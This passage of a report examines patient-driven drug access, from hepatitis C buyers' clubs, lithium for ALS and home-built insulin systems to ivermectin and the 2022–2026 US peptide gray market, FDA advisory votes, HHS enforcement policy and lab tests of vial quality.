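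The boldest claim for the clubs is that they lowered prices even for patients who never used them. *Treatment advocate tactics to expand access to antiviral therapy for HIV* (Grillon, Krishtel and colleagues, 2018) explains how this might work. A government can bargain by delaying a deal or limiting how many patients it will treat, but drug companies know that public pressure from very ill patients will eventually force it to give in. If those patients can import generics, the government has "breathing space" to hold out for a better price. The paper, which Freeman co-wrote, names Australia, New Zealand, Italy and Switzerland as countries where quick and favorable deals followed effective clubs.

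Australia got a good deal, but the promise of so many patients gave the companies a reason to accept a low price per person with or without a buyers' club. The government agreed to spend about AU$250 million a year however many people it treated, with the companies paying for any treatment above that limit. Health Policy Watch's *Netflix pricing model eases Australians access to expensive hepatitis C drugs* puts the cost at $7,352 per patient, compared with an estimated $55,000 under Australia's usual arrangements. The negotiations were not quick, since subsidies began two years after approval. The club's 1,400 patients were less than 1% of the 230,000 Australians with hepatitis C, while the subsidized program treated about 43,000 people in its first 16 months.

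Portugal and Spain got similar prices without appearing on Grillon's list. Portugal reached a deal in February 2015, more than a year before Australia's subsidies began, after patients had campaigned in the media and parliament. It paid less than €7,000 per patient, and at first it paid only if the treatment worked. Spain paid less than €8,000.

Switzerland best supports the claim. Authorities there restricted the drugs to people with advanced liver damage, and the campaign group Swiss Hepatitis helped other patients import Indian generics through a club. Kind and colleagues write that this led officials and companies to resume negotiations. The companies then halved the original price, and in 2017 Switzerland lifted the restriction. The sequence fits the claim, but two of the three authors worked for Swiss Hepatitis, and the group was running a media campaign at the same time. The restriction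 had also lasted three years, so the settlement was not rapid.

Ghinea and colleagues say importing "may play an indirect role" in securing discounts, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. A government's power to override a patent has had a more visible effect. In 2017 Malaysia authorized generic sofosbuvir without Gilead's consent, and Gilead responded by adding Malaysia, Thailand, Ukraine and Belarus to the countries its Indian licensees could supply.

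Importing could also harm other patients. KFF's *Hepatitis C 'Buyers' Club' Highlights Issues Surrounding Access To Drugs* reports Ghinea's worry that companies will stop offering the discounts if too many people in rich countries buy the generics meant for poor countries. The clubs were probably too small to cause this, just as they were too small to have much direct effect on company revenue.

### Checking a known drug and choosing an untested one

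The hepatitis C and PrEP clubs supplied copies of proven drugs, which leave buyers with less to find out than any other class of treatment. Large trials had already established that the drugs worked, what dose to take and what the side effects were. A laboratory could compare each product with the known drug, and a hepatitis C patient could learn from a blood test within months whether the treatment had worked. FixHepC made sure that people received the right drug and took it under medical supervision.

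Its members could not have learned from those checks whether an untested molecule was safe or effective. Purity tests of gray-market peptides have the same limit. Some AIDS clubs also tested their products and worked with doctors, yet most of their best-known experimental treatments failed.

REDEMPTION's registry entry, reproduced by Veeva in *Reviewing DAA Efficacy Managing Patient Treatment in Online Neighbourhoods*, lists a secondary goal of answering questions that trials had not settled, including whether sofosbuvir with daclatasvir could treat every strain. Most of FixHepC's genotype 3 patients took that combination, and they relapsed more often than patients with other strains. Freeman suggested that they might need 16 weeks of treatment instead of 12. Researchers would have to randomly assign similar patients to 12 or 16 weeks to test this.

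## 2008 to 2022: treatment instructions spread online

The AIDS and hepatitis C clubs put most of their effort into obtaining drugs. In the three cases below, ordinary pharmacies already stocked the drug, and patients shared a claim about a new use for it or a method of giving it. These cases are therefore the closest precedents for AI-generated protocols, which may also use only existing substances.

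### Lithium for ALS

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that control muscles and usually kills within three to five years. The only approved drug in 2008, riluzole, helped modestly. That February, *Lithium delays progression of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* (Fornai, Longone and colleagues, 2008) reported that lithium, an old drug for bipolar disorder, had lengthened the lives of mice with an ALS mutation by about a third. It seemed to help people even more. All 16 patients who took lithium with riluzole were alive after 15 months, while 29% of the 28 who took riluzole alone had died.

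There was no placebo, and the lithium patients appeared to have had a slower form of the disease from the start, according to Scientific American's *Control Group*. That could explain much of the result. If people with slow disease have a 10% risk of dying within 15 months, a group of 16 has about a 19% chance of no deaths (0.9^16), even if lithium does nothing.

Patients started taking lithium without waiting for a larger study. David Saunders, a 44-year-old with ALS, read about the Italian research before the paper appeared in English and began taking the drug in January 2008. Five weeks later he said his hands moved better, according to Alzforum's *Study Looks to Lithium for Treating ALS*. Doctors could legally prescribe lithium off-label, and many did when large numbers of patients asked for it. Cathy Wolf, a psychologist with ALS, attributed the miraculous recoveries others described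 online to the placebo effect, but in May she asked for a prescription too. She stopped within three weeks because lithium made her jittery.

PatientsLikeMe, a website where people with the same illness compare treatments and symptoms, asked its lithium users to record the lithium levels in their blood and their scores on a 48-point scale of physical function. Within weeks of the paper's publication, it was tracking 80 of them. Eventually 348 members began treatment. Swan (2012), in *Crowdsourced Health Research Studies*, reports that 149 supplied data for at least two months and 78 took the drug for a year.

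People who chose lithium might differ from those who did not, so the site's researchers, Wicks and colleagues, used an algorithm to match each user with three nonusers whose disease had been progressing at a similar rate. They selected 447 nonusers in all and published the analysis in 2011. In a later trial, patients on a placebo lost about nine points a year on the function scale. If the people who chose lithium had already been losing only six, a useless drug would seem to prevent three points of loss a year in a comparison with average patients, but none in a comparison with matched ones.

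The analysis found no benefit. Matching cannot correct for differences that nobody recorded, but the most obvious remaining biases favored lithium. Users scored themselves, knew they were taking the drug and hoped it would work. Nearly a third stopped early because of side effects, and people who stay on a treatment are often healthier. A negative result despite these biases is more convincing than a positive one would have been. The researchers also put their data online so that others could check the calculations (Zimmerman, 2011, *Patient-Driven Social Network Refutes Study, Publishes Its Own Results*).

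### What the formal trials added

*Lithium in patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (LiCALS)* (2013) describes the most conventional trial of the drug and reviews the earlier ones.

| Published | Patients | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 84 | Placebo | Stopped early because success was very unlikely |
| 2010 | 171 | A dose thought too low to work | Stopped early after 117 patients discontinued treatment |
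| 2011 | 107 | Patients from past studies | No benefit |
| 2012 | 133 | Placebo | No benefit |
| 2013 (LiCALS) | 214 | Placebo | 50% alive after 18 months on lithium, 59% on placebo |

The survival difference in LiCALS could easily be due to chance. The trial ruled out a benefit close to the one in the Italian study, but it was too small to exclude a modest benefit like riluzole's. Of the 107 patients assigned to lithium, 29 stopped taking it because of adverse events, compared with 12 of the 107 on placebo.

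PatientsLikeMe was fast mainly because it started early. It was collecting data more than a year before LiCALS enrolled its first patient in May 2009, and anyone could follow the results online. Researchers presented three negative trials in April 2010, before PatientsLikeMe published its analysis, which was also negative.

Self-treatment made those trials harder to run. Patients could get lithium from their own doctors, so researchers changed their designs to attract volunteers. One trial let people on placebo switch to lithium if their disease progressed. Some participants dropped out because they thought they were in the control group. Others compared side effects to work out who was getting the real drug, according to *Could digital patient communities be the launch pad for patient-centric trial design?* Participants in the AIDS trials had sent their pills to laboratories to find out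 the same thing.

The patients were also fairly lucky in their choice of drug. People with ALS had earlier taken minocycline, an acne antibiotic, after a promising report in 2004. Trials later found that patients on it did worse than those on placebo.

Lithium may still help a minority of patients. *Meta-analysis of pharmacogenetic interactions in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis clinical trials* pooled patient records from the Dutch, British and Italian trials and sorted them by genotype. Among patients with one variant of the gene UNC13A (fewer than 20%), survival was 69.7% with lithium and 40% without it, according to *Role of the UNC13 family in human diseases*. Researchers looked for this pattern only after the trials had ended, so it could be a coincidence. A randomized trial in people with that variant ended in November 2025, but its CTIS entry, *Magnet Study*, lists no results. PatientsLikeMe's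 analysis compared average outcomes, so it could have missed a benefit confined to such a small group.

### Home-built insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and have to take it for life. Without enough insulin, they can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acids in the blood. An overdose can make them unconscious within hours. They have to judge the dose many times a day, and their glucose can fall dangerously while they sleep.

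In 2013 patients could buy insulin pumps and continuous glucose sensors, but companies did not yet sell a system that constantly adjusted the pump to the sensor's readings. A group of patients and relatives began building their own under the slogan "We Are Not Waiting". Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, and her partner wrote software that connected the two devices and made the code public in 2015 as OpenAPS, for "artificial pancreas system". Other volunteers later developed the phone apps AndroidAPS and Loop.

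The software works in a cycle:

1. The sensor under the skin sends a new glucose reading, typically every five minutes.
2. The software predicts where glucose is heading, allowing for insulin that is still active and any food the user has entered.
3. It raises, lowers or pauses the pump's background flow of insulin.
4. The next reading shows whether glucose is moving as predicted, and the software corrects its course.

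Users still have to request the larger doses they need at meals. In OpenAPS, each change to the background flow expires after a short time, so the pump returns to its usual rate if the connection breaks.

Each user builds a do-it-yourself artificial pancreas from parts, so no finished product is sold. *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* gives this as the reason that neither FDA nor any other authority regulates these systems. By 2022, thousands of people worldwide were using one, according to The Hospitalist (2022).

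The first large study, *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021), followed 558 people for six months after they started using Loop. The share of time their glucose was in the target range rose from 67% to 73%, or nearly an hour and a half more each day. But the study had no control group, and people who had just taken on such a project were probably paying more attention to their diabetes in general.

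CREATE, a randomized trial in New Zealand published in September 2022, addressed this problem. It enrolled 48 children and 49 adults, aged 7 to 70, many of whom had little or no experience with automated insulin delivery (Medical Xpress, 2022). Half used a version of AndroidAPS, while the others had a pump and a sensor but adjusted their insulin themselves. The American College of Physicians' *In T1DM, open-source automated insulin delivery increased glucose time in target* (2023) gives the results after 24 weeks.

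| Time in target range | At the start | After 24 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Automated delivery | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Pump and sensor without automation | 57.7% | 54.5% |

The automated group gained 10 percentage points while the other lost 3.2, a difference of about three hours a day. According to the trial summary reproduced with Murata, Takita and Kami's letter *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (2022), nobody in either group had ketoacidosis or severe low glucose, and two people left the automated group because of connection problems. Fewer than 50 people used the software, for less than six months, so the trial could easily have missed a rare but fatal fault. The researchers also gave participants a matched pump, sensor and app, so the trial tested the software more than the work of building a system at home.

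Home-built artificial pancreas systems seem to control glucose about as well as commercial ones. Wilkinson and de Bock (2023) drew this conclusion in *Analysis of “Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System”* from a trial in which 20 people used AndroidAPS for four weeks. They raised no safety concerns, but a trial with so few people was unlikely to reveal any but common problems.

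In January 2023 the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop, a version of Loop developed by the nonprofit Tidepool. Patients had been using the method for years by then. Some of Tidepool's staff had helped write the study of 558 users. Home-built systems remain important where companies sell no alternative. When *Initiation of Hybrid Closed‐Loop Artificial Pancreas System Improves Glycemic Control* described a hospital patient in China who used AndroidAPS, no commercial system was available there.

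### Why it was safe enough

Doctors had used insulin for decades and knew what it does, how quickly it acts and what an overdose looks like. The new part was a rule for timing doses, and glucose readings showed hundreds of times a day whether it was working. A user who saw glucose falling could eat some sugar and switch the software off.

The code was also public, so programmers who depended on the software, or whose children did, could inspect it, report faults and share corrections with everyone else. This was plausibly a safeguard, but none of the studies compared public with secret code, so its contribution to the good safety record is unknown.

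Neither safeguard works if the readings are wrong. In 2019 the FDA warned against unauthorized diabetes devices after a patient's homemade setup misread the sensor's signal as high glucose. The automated dosing system then gave the patient an insulin overdose that required medical treatment.

### Hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin

Hydroxychloroquine is an old malaria drug that also treats lupus. US prescriptions surged in March 2020 after a small French study suggested that it cleared the COVID-19 virus and President Trump praised the drug. FDA authorized emergency use in hospitals the same month. In June, RECOVERY, a large British trial, found that the drug did not reduce deaths among hospital patients, and FDA revoked the authorization.

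Ivermectin, a treatment for parasites, was used against COVID-19 for longer. Laboratory experiments had shown that it could suppress the virus in cells. By June 2020 as many as eight Latin American countries were handing it out in treatment kits, and Peru distributed more than 100,000 kits that July, according to *COVID-19 and a Tale of Three Drugs*. In the United States, prescriptions rose from about 3,600 a week before the pandemic to more than 39,000 in early 2021. That August the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) warned that pharmacies had dispensed more than 88,000 prescriptions in one week, 24 times the pre-pandemic number.

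Faulty research had helped to create this demand. One large study, which claimed that ivermectin cut deaths by up to 99%, was viewed online more than 150,000 times and included in several pooled analyses before it was retracted, according to *Ivermectin Prescription Fill Rates Among U.S. Military Members*. The pooled analyses looked like independent support for ivermectin but were partly based on the same bad data.

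Calls to poison centers about ivermectin also increased. *Exposures to Bleach, Peroxide, Disinfectants, Antimalarials, and Ivermectin* found that the monthly number of reported exposures in California grew by an average of two each month after December 2020. The numbers are small, though poison centers hear about only some of the people who fall ill. In one reported case, a nine-year-old who had taken ivermectin to prevent COVID-19 developed vision problems and lost coordination.

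The report of that case, *Acute Visual Disturbances and Ataxia Secondary to Attempted COVID-19 Prophylaxis With Ivermectin*, also summarizes two large placebo-controlled trials. In the first, with 1,358 patients at risk of severe illness, ivermectin did not meaningfully reduce hospital admissions or long emergency visits. The second tested a higher dose for longer in 1,206 adults, and the median time to lasting recovery was 11 days with both ivermectin and placebo. The trials appeared in 2022 and 2023, well after the surge the CDC had warned about.

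That 11-day recovery helps explain why so many people trusted the drug. People who took ivermectin usually got better soon afterward, but so did people who took a placebo. The study *Social Media and COVID-19* counted 42,255 South African posts that mentioned ivermectin and rated 80% of them as positive. Many users believed that the drug quickly relieved their symptoms.

Doctors could make the same mistake about deaths. Suppose each of a doctor's COVID-19 patients has a 1% chance of dying without treatment. If the doctor gives 100 of them a useless drug, there is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that none will die. The doctor may then reasonably but wrongly credit the drug.

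### Does fast feedback explain the outcomes?

| Treatment | Evidence beforehand | What users could observe | Who corrected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium for ALS | Mice and 16 treated patients | Decline over months | PatientsLikeMe's members and staff, and trial researchers |
| Home-built insulin delivery | Insulin proven, software new | Glucose every few minutes | Users and volunteer programmers, later trial researchers |
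| Hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin | Laboratory work and weak or false studies | Recovery within days or weeks | Trial researchers, regulators and outside critics of the studies |

Speed explains only part of the difference, because feedback also has to show what would have happened without the treatment. People who took ivermectin learned within two weeks whether they had recovered, much sooner than people with ALS could learn anything useful, yet the ALS patients reached the right answer and many ivermectin users did not. Someone with diabetes can compare nights with the software on and nights with it off. COVID-19 runs its course once and ALS only gets worse, so patients with either disease need a comparison group. PatientsLikeMe built one for its ALS patients, while people taking ivermectin mostly exchanged stories.

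Feedback also covers only what somebody measures. If the pump had contained an untested drug, a glucose sensor would not have revealed liver damage. A patient who follows a chatbot's dosing advice and checks a single blood marker could miss harm in the same way. Insulin users could rely on glucose readings because decades of research had already dealt with most of the other risks.

Corrections help only if people accept them. The ALS patients had collected much of the evidence against lithium themselves, which may have made it easier to believe. The corrections about ivermectin came from health agencies that some users distrusted, while doctors' groups in the United States and Brazil kept promoting the drug. *Efficacy of Ivermectin, Chloroquine/Hydroxychloroquine, and Azithromycin in Managing COVID-19* reports that sales in Brazil rose from 1.5 million units in December 2021 to 5.5 million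 in January 2022. By then, the study claiming the huge drop in deaths had been gone for about six months from the website that had posted it.

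## 2022 to 2026: how the peptide gray market grew and how regulators responded

FDA has never approved most of the peptides that Americans now inject to heal injuries, build muscle or sleep better, so, unlike lithium, insulin and ivermectin, they are not stocked in ordinary pharmacies. Buyers often get both the peptides and the instructions online, usually from a business rather than from other patients, and many buyers are not ill.

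### Why peptides suit a gray market

Some peptides, such as the weight-loss drug semaglutide, are approved medicines. Others imitate natural molecules but have had little testing. BPC-157 derives from a peptide in human stomach juices, and TB-500 is related to a molecule in many types of cells, according to Michigan Public's *Peptides get their regulatory closeup* (2026).

Once a manufacturer knows a peptide's sequence, it can usually make the chain of amino acids cheaply to order, with the same equipment it uses for other peptides. Antibodies are much harder to copy because manufacturers have to produce them in living cells. The finished peptide is a freeze-dried powder that holds up well in the mail. Digestion destroys most peptides, so users inject them.

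US law also gives pharmacies more freedom to compound peptides than larger molecules. FDA treats a chain of more than 40 amino acids as a biological product, which pharmacies may not compound. A shorter chain counts as an ordinary drug, so a pharmacy may compound it if it meets one of the three conditions for ingredients, such as being on FDA's special list.

### How weight-loss drugs made self-injection ordinary

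Semaglutide and a rival drug, tirzepatide, imitate gut hormones that reduce appetite. FDA approved semaglutide for weight loss in 2021, as a weekly injection that patients give themselves. Demand soon exceeded supply, and by the end of 2022 both drugs were on FDA's shortage list.

The ban on routine copying by pharmacies does not apply to drugs in shortage, an exception meant to cover temporary gaps in supply. Telehealth companies used it to build a national business in compounded semaglutide and tirzepatide. They advertised the drugs, arranged prescriptions online and had pharmacies mail them to customers, often for much less than the brand-name price. FDA declared the tirzepatide shortage over in December 2024 and the semaglutide shortage over in February 2025, and it gave compounders until that spring to stop. Some continued, arguing that a changed dose or an added vitamin made their product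 more than a copy. FDA has sent telehealth companies more than 80 warning letters about how they market these drugs, according to DLA Piper's *Compounding at the crossroads* (2026).

Meanwhile, many people had become used to ordering injectable drugs from a website. The brands mostly came in pens that deliver a preset dose, while compounded versions often came as a vial with separate syringes, much like gray-market peptides. When compounding became harder, customers who could not afford the brands already knew how to use the gray-market version. It is plausible that many switched, but there is no good count.

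### Retatrutide

Eli Lilly's experimental drug retatrutide acts on three hormone receptors, while tirzepatide acts on two and semaglutide on one. In a Phase 2 trial of 338 adults, published in 2023, people on the highest dose lost an average of 24% of their weight in 48 weeks, compared with 2% on a placebo. Online sellers soon offered copies as research chemicals, while Lilly was still running Phase 3 trials. Pharmacies cannot lawfully compound retatrutide because it meets none of the three conditions for ingredients.

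The closest precedent for the copying of retatrutide is ddC, an HIV drug that activists copied while Roche was testing it. Both drugs had shown promise in people before the copies appeared, so buyers had more reason to expect a benefit than people who inject BPC-157. By Citeline's figures, a drug that has passed Phase 2 has about a 51% chance of approval, and retatrutide's chance is probably higher because its effect was so large. But its trial was too small to reveal much about rare harms. Even if all 338 participants had taken retatrutide, there would have been a 71% chance of seeing no cases of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000 (0.999^338).

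People with AIDS who took ddC had only a few approved treatments and were trying to stay alive. People who buy retatrutide could take semaglutide or tirzepatide, both tested in large trials, if they can afford them, but they want to lose more weight or pay less. Demand for a drug can therefore arise before its trials finish, even when good approved treatments exist. Expanded access would not meet this demand, because it is for seriously ill patients who have no comparable option.

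### The 2023 restrictions

Until 2025, FDA sorted ingredients nominated for its compounding list into categories. It still generally doesn't act against pharmacies for using a Category 1 substance while it makes a final decision. Category 2 was for substances that might pose significant safety risks, and a pharmacy that used one could expect FDA to act against it. In September 2023, FDA put more than a dozen peptides in Category 2, including BPC-157 and TB-500. It cited possible immune reactions, impurities and a shortage of human data, according to McDermott's *PCAC backs majority of peptides in two-day public meeting* (2026).

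Supporters of peptides describe this as the loss of a legal supply. FDA disagrees because the peptides never met the conditions in the 1997 compounding law, even though pharmacies had been making some of them. *The PEPTIDE-L Wave Rolls On!* (Snow, Palmer and Bass, 2026) describes a meeting in which an FDA official said that adding them to the list now would be the "first time creating legal access".

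The 2023 restrictions probably pushed some patients toward research-use-only products. Semuels (2026), in *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides*, reports the advocates' view that consumers turned to other sources, including Chinese suppliers, once pharmacies could no longer help them. The chief medical officer of the telehealth company Hims & Hers told FDA's advisers that a colleague had sent him a photograph of a corner shop in Queens selling peptides. Many of the people who blame the restrictions also hope to sell peptides legally. But 2023 was also the middle of the weight-loss boom, and podcasters and influencers were promoting peptides to people who had never had a prescription for one. Without sales figures from before and after the restrictions, nobody can tell how much each cause contributed to the gray market.

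### How many people use peptides, and why

Estimates of the market's size are poor. Caplin News' *Committee reviews controversial peptides as ethics questions emerge* puts it at $70 billion but gives no basis for the number. If each buyer spent $1,000 a year, that would take 70 million buyers, or about a quarter of American adults. The figure makes sense only if it includes approved drugs such as semaglutide, or covers much more than the United States. When the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), FDA's parent department, relaxed the rules in October 2026, its notice referred to "data regarding utilization of peptides" but gave no numbers.

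Peptide users are hard to count because sellers label the vials as laboratory chemicals, which is also what allows the market to exist. The sales do not appear in prescription records, and buyers have no reason to report them. A survey that asks about "peptides" without naming the products will also count people on approved weight-loss drugs. The AIDS clubs knew roughly how many clients they had, and FixHepC could follow most of its patients through blood tests. For peptides there is only indirect evidence, such as the amount of advertising and the interest of large telehealth companies. This evidence suggests a market far larger than the AIDS clubs or FixHepC served, but it is not enough to estimate the number of users.

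Descriptions of the users are nearly as uncertain, because they come mostly from sellers, clinics and journalists. People in the online "biohacking" community, who experiment on their own bodies, take peptides for muscle recovery, sleep, concentration and weight loss. Others hope for better skin, more energy or a longer life. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has said he used peptides on injuries "to really good effect". Some buyers are athletes, although sports authorities ban BPC-157 and TB-500.

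People with chronic illness are also in the market. In 2026, FDA reviewed peptides for conditions including ulcerative colitis, migraine, insomnia and opioid withdrawal. FDA chose which uses to evaluate, so the list does not show how many patients with each condition take peptides. At FDA's meeting, supporters cited unmet needs and clinicians' long experience with the products. They also explained that patients cannot just wait for approval, because many of these molecules are simple and have been used for years, which makes them hard to patent and gives companies little reason to pay for trials. The lack of trials also rules out expanded access and Right to Try.

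A person with a painful illness that approved drugs have not helped may reasonably accept more risk than someone who wants to recover faster from workouts. Both buy the same vials, and the advertising doesn't distinguish between them. "I'm concerned we're responding to a market-induced demand," said Elizabeth Rebello, a doctor on FDA's advisory panel, quoted in *RFK Jr.’s peptide push narrowly gains backing from FDA advisers* (Perrone, 2026).

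### The July 2026 votes

In February 2026 Kennedy told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he was "very anxious" to make peptides easier to get from ethical suppliers. He said many of the restricted peptides might move to Category 1. In April FDA removed 12 of them from Category 2, saying the companies and groups that nominated them had withdrawn the nominations. As National Law Review pointed out, a substance that leaves Category 2 does not automatically enter Category 1, so pharmacies still had no permission to use the 12 peptides.

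FDA then asked its Pharmacy Compounding Advisory Committee whether seven of the 12 should go on the list. The committee met on July 23 and 24. FDA's scientists recommended against all seven, and the committee backed six.

| Peptide | Use that FDA reviewed | Yes | No | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPC-157 | Ulcerative colitis | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| KPV | Wound healing, inflammation | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| TB-500 | Wound healing | 8 | 6 | 1 |
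| MOTS-c | Obesity, osteoporosis | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Epitalon | Insomnia | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Semax | Reduced blood flow to the brain, migraine, facial nerve pain | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Emideltide | Opioid withdrawal, insomnia, narcolepsy | 6 | 7 | 1 |

These tallies are from McDermott. DLA Piper reports 8–6 for MOTS-c, which would not change the result, but AJMC's *FDA Panel Backs 6 Peptides for Compounding* (2026) has the same count as McDermott.

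Earlier versions of the committee consisted mainly of academics. In June, FDA added eight members. NOTUS's *FDA Advisers With Ties to the Peptide Industry Recommend Unapproved Peptides* reports that Kennedy appointed all eight, that six run clinics that sell peptides, and that all eight voted for wider access. If each of them voted for BPC-157, they supplied all eight of its votes. *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that FDA also added several temporary members with academic or clinical backgrounds a few days before the meeting. Without these temporary members, the majorities would probably have been larger.

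The close votes reflect who was on the panel more than the strength of the data. A clinic owner mostly hears from customers who come back, the same weakness that made laetrile practitioners' best cases poor evidence. People who prescribe peptides do know things about their patients that academics do not, and a financial interest does not make someone wrong about a drug.

FDA's staff had two main objections. The first was the lack of human studies. Semuels reports that they found none for TB-500 or KPV, and that the only trial of BPC-157 for ulcerative colitis was described in a conference abstract about 46 people who had received it as an enema. The second was that the names do not identify a particular substance. "TB-500" usually refers to a fragment of 17 amino acids, but the sequence and weight vary between vendors. Snow and colleagues recount that an FDA official asked the committee whether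 anyone knew which version a patient with a prescription would get. Some supporters answered that they were applying the criteria for compounding, which are looser than those for approving a drug, and would leave the rest to the patient's doctor and pharmacist.

Patients' experience with compounded peptides is unlikely to fill these gaps. Joshua Mailman, the panel's patient representative, noted that these peptides have no common dose or way of being taken, and that nobody tracks how they interact with other drugs. FDA said information from patients' use could support an application to start trials but could not replace trials.

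### Would pharmacy supply reduce harm?

Most of the members who voted yes argued that people will inject the peptides anyway and are safer with a doctor and a licensed pharmacy. They did not claim that the peptides were proven. Haleem Mohammed, a panel member and chief medical officer of a telehealth company, asked whether he would do greater harm by "saying no to this and pushing it to the gray market". Larry Waites had defended the Compound Q trial on the same grounds in 1989.

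The argument is sound for people who already inject peptides, if they switch, but it ignores people who would start only because a pharmacy offers peptides. Suppose 1,000 people use gray-market peptides and 20 are injured each year, ten by contaminated or mislabeled vials and ten by the peptides themselves. If 500 of them switch to a clean pharmacy product, there are five fewer injuries a year. But the pharmacy product would still injure one in every 100 newcomers a year, so 500 newcomers would cancel the gain. These numbers are invented and leave out any benefit from the peptides. Pharmacy supply looks better if contamination causes most of the harm, but a small number of newcomers is enough to increase total injuries if the peptides themselves cause most of it.

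Pharmacy sales are likely to attract new users. Perrone reported that telehealth companies would probably advertise more heavily once pharmacies could supply the products. Some customers will also assume that FDA has approved anything a pharmacy sells. Adriane Fugh-Berman, a pharmacologist at Georgetown University, asked the panel whether the government would endorse manufacturing heroin because it was cleaner than the street version. The comparison is unfair, since peptides are not known to be nearly as dangerous as heroin, but she is right that a large market is a reason to study a product.

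Most existing users may also be reluctant to switch to pharmacy peptides, because they would need a prescription and insurers are unlikely to pay. Someone who already has a cheap online supplier may see little reason to change.

### The October policy and the position in December

Listing a substance requires a formal rule, which can take 12 to 24 months, according to AJMC. Without waiting for one, Kennedy signed HHS's *Enforcement Discretion Policy Regarding 503A Compounding Using Certain Peptide Bulk Drug Substances* (2026) on October 28, 2026, under which the department does not intend to act against licensed pharmacies, federal facilities or doctors that compound the six peptides the committee had backed. FDA normally issues such policies, but this one came from the secretary's office, as Steinzor (2026) points out in *5 Things to Know About HHS's Interim Peptide Compounding Policy*.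 It also went against the advice of FDA's own scientists.

While the White House was reviewing the draft, its officials met with four groups. Three stood to gain from wider access or represented people who did: an association of peptide practitioners, Hims & Hers, and the compounding pharmacies' trade group. The fourth was a consumer organization, the Center for Science in the Public Interest.

HHS presents the policy as a way to fight the black market. Pharmacies must have a prescription for each patient, use traceable ingredients, test for quality and report safety problems. The reporting requirement is an improvement, because ordinary compounding pharmacies do not otherwise have to report adverse events to FDA. Critics find the conditions too weak. The physician Gounder (2026) argues in *HHS gave 6 peptides permission without proof* that there are few checks on the finished vial.

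Like the 1988 policy on importing AIDS drugs, this policy does not change the law, and the government can withdraw it at any time. The 1988 policy excluded commercial distribution, but this one lets businesses sell substances that FDA had classed as potentially unsafe three years earlier.

Supply will probably grow slowly. The policy covers only ordinary compounding pharmacies (503As), not the larger outsourcing facilities. In NPR's *Trump administration will allow pharmacies to make popular peptides* (2026), the head of a Florida compounding company said he expected to make just one of the six peptides. "I don't think all the [503]As in the country could meet the demand," he said. Suppliers also have to show that their ingredients meet the conditions, and in July DLA Piper reported that compliant ingredients for several of the peptides were not available in large quantities.

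In early December 2026 the six peptides therefore appear to be tolerated but not legal. The policy has no end date, according to the pharmacists' association notice *FDA grants enforcement discretion to compounding six peptides* (NCPA, 2026). Public comments were due by mid-November. FDA said in July that it would propose a rule but gave no date, and a final rule is unlikely before the second half of 2027. The Partnership for Safe Medicines, a group of pharmacy organizations, has petitioned FDA to disregard the July votes, arguing that there is too little evidence of safety and that the new committee broke federal law on advisory panels and ethics. The committee is due to consider five more peptides by the end of February 2027.

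### Enforcement against sellers

The October policy does not protect research-use-only sellers. In August 2026 FDA sent warning letters to five of them. The sellers labeled their products as not for human use, but their websites included dosing information, injection instructions and dose calculators. FDA treated this as proof that the companies expected customers to inject the products. Legal 500's *Federal Regulators And State Boards Crack Down On RUO Peptides* (2026) notes that the letters did not mention any of the six peptides the committee had just endorsed.

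In a warning letter, FDA threatens seizure or a court order but imposes no penalty. It is unclear how many sellers stopped after a warning and how many carried on or reopened under another name, so we don't know how well the letters work. Sellers may also learn from the letters to remove the instructions from their websites, which would leave buyers to find instructions elsewhere.

Prosecution is a stronger threat. In the summer of 2026 the head of one peptide company was sentenced to 70 months in prison and had to forfeit $5 million. He had sold peptides as "for research use only," but he had also committed fraud. CBS News' *In the unbridled online marketplace for peptides, one vendor is sentenced* (2026), apparently about the same case, reports that the company had deceived customers and sold products adulterated with steroids. The sentence may frighten other sellers, but it does not show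 how a court would punish someone who sold the right peptide under a false label and did nothing else wrong.

Kennedy's promise covers only federal enforcement, and states regulate the doctors and pharmacies. In June 2026 Alabama's medical board reminded doctors that they must get their drugs from suppliers permitted by the state pharmacy board, which rules out research-grade vials. Ohio's pharmacy board has gone further and suspended some pharmacies that compounded peptides, including BPC-157, without federal authorization. Jeff Cohen, a cofounder of the American Peptide Association, told Reuters that states might not follow the federal government in relaxing the rules. Law360's *Peptide Sales Put State Pharmacy Enforcement In Focus* raises the question of whether states have the capacity to police the new trade. Unless Ohio's board changes its position, a pharmacy there that relies on the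 October policy could still lose its license.

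## What is known about the quality, harms and benefits of gray-market peptides

A vial of peptide bought online may not match its label, and even if it does, the peptide may be useless or harmful to the person who injects it. Laboratories have tested thousands of vials, so mislabeling is fairly well documented, but much less is known about whether the peptides work or are safe.

### What laboratories found in the vials

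*Evaluation of Research Grade Peptides Marketed Directly to Consumers* (Mendias and Awan, 2026) analyzed test results for 6,441 samples of 14 peptides from 203 companies. Buyers and sellers sent the samples between December 2024 and April 2026 to Finnrick Analytics, a Texas testing company that publishes its results.

The named peptide was missing from 156 of the vials (2.4%). For the others, the study looked at purity and at whether the vial held the amount of peptide the seller claimed on the label. Purity is the named peptide's share of everything the test detects, so broken or wrongly assembled chains lower it. A vial can be 99.9% pure and still hold half or twice the labeled amount.

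The study applied two standards. The looser one approximates the rules for compounded drugs and requires at least 98% purity and 90–110% of the labeled amount. The stricter one approximates the standards for approved, factory-made drugs and requires 99.5% purity and 95–105% of the labeled amount.

| Result | Compounding standard | Manufacturing standard |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 58.4% | 28.9% |
| Wrong amount only | 32.8% | 44.3% |
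| Too impure only | 3.0% | 8.4% |
| Wrong amount and too impure | 3.3% | 15.9% |
| Named peptide missing | 2.4% | 2.4% |
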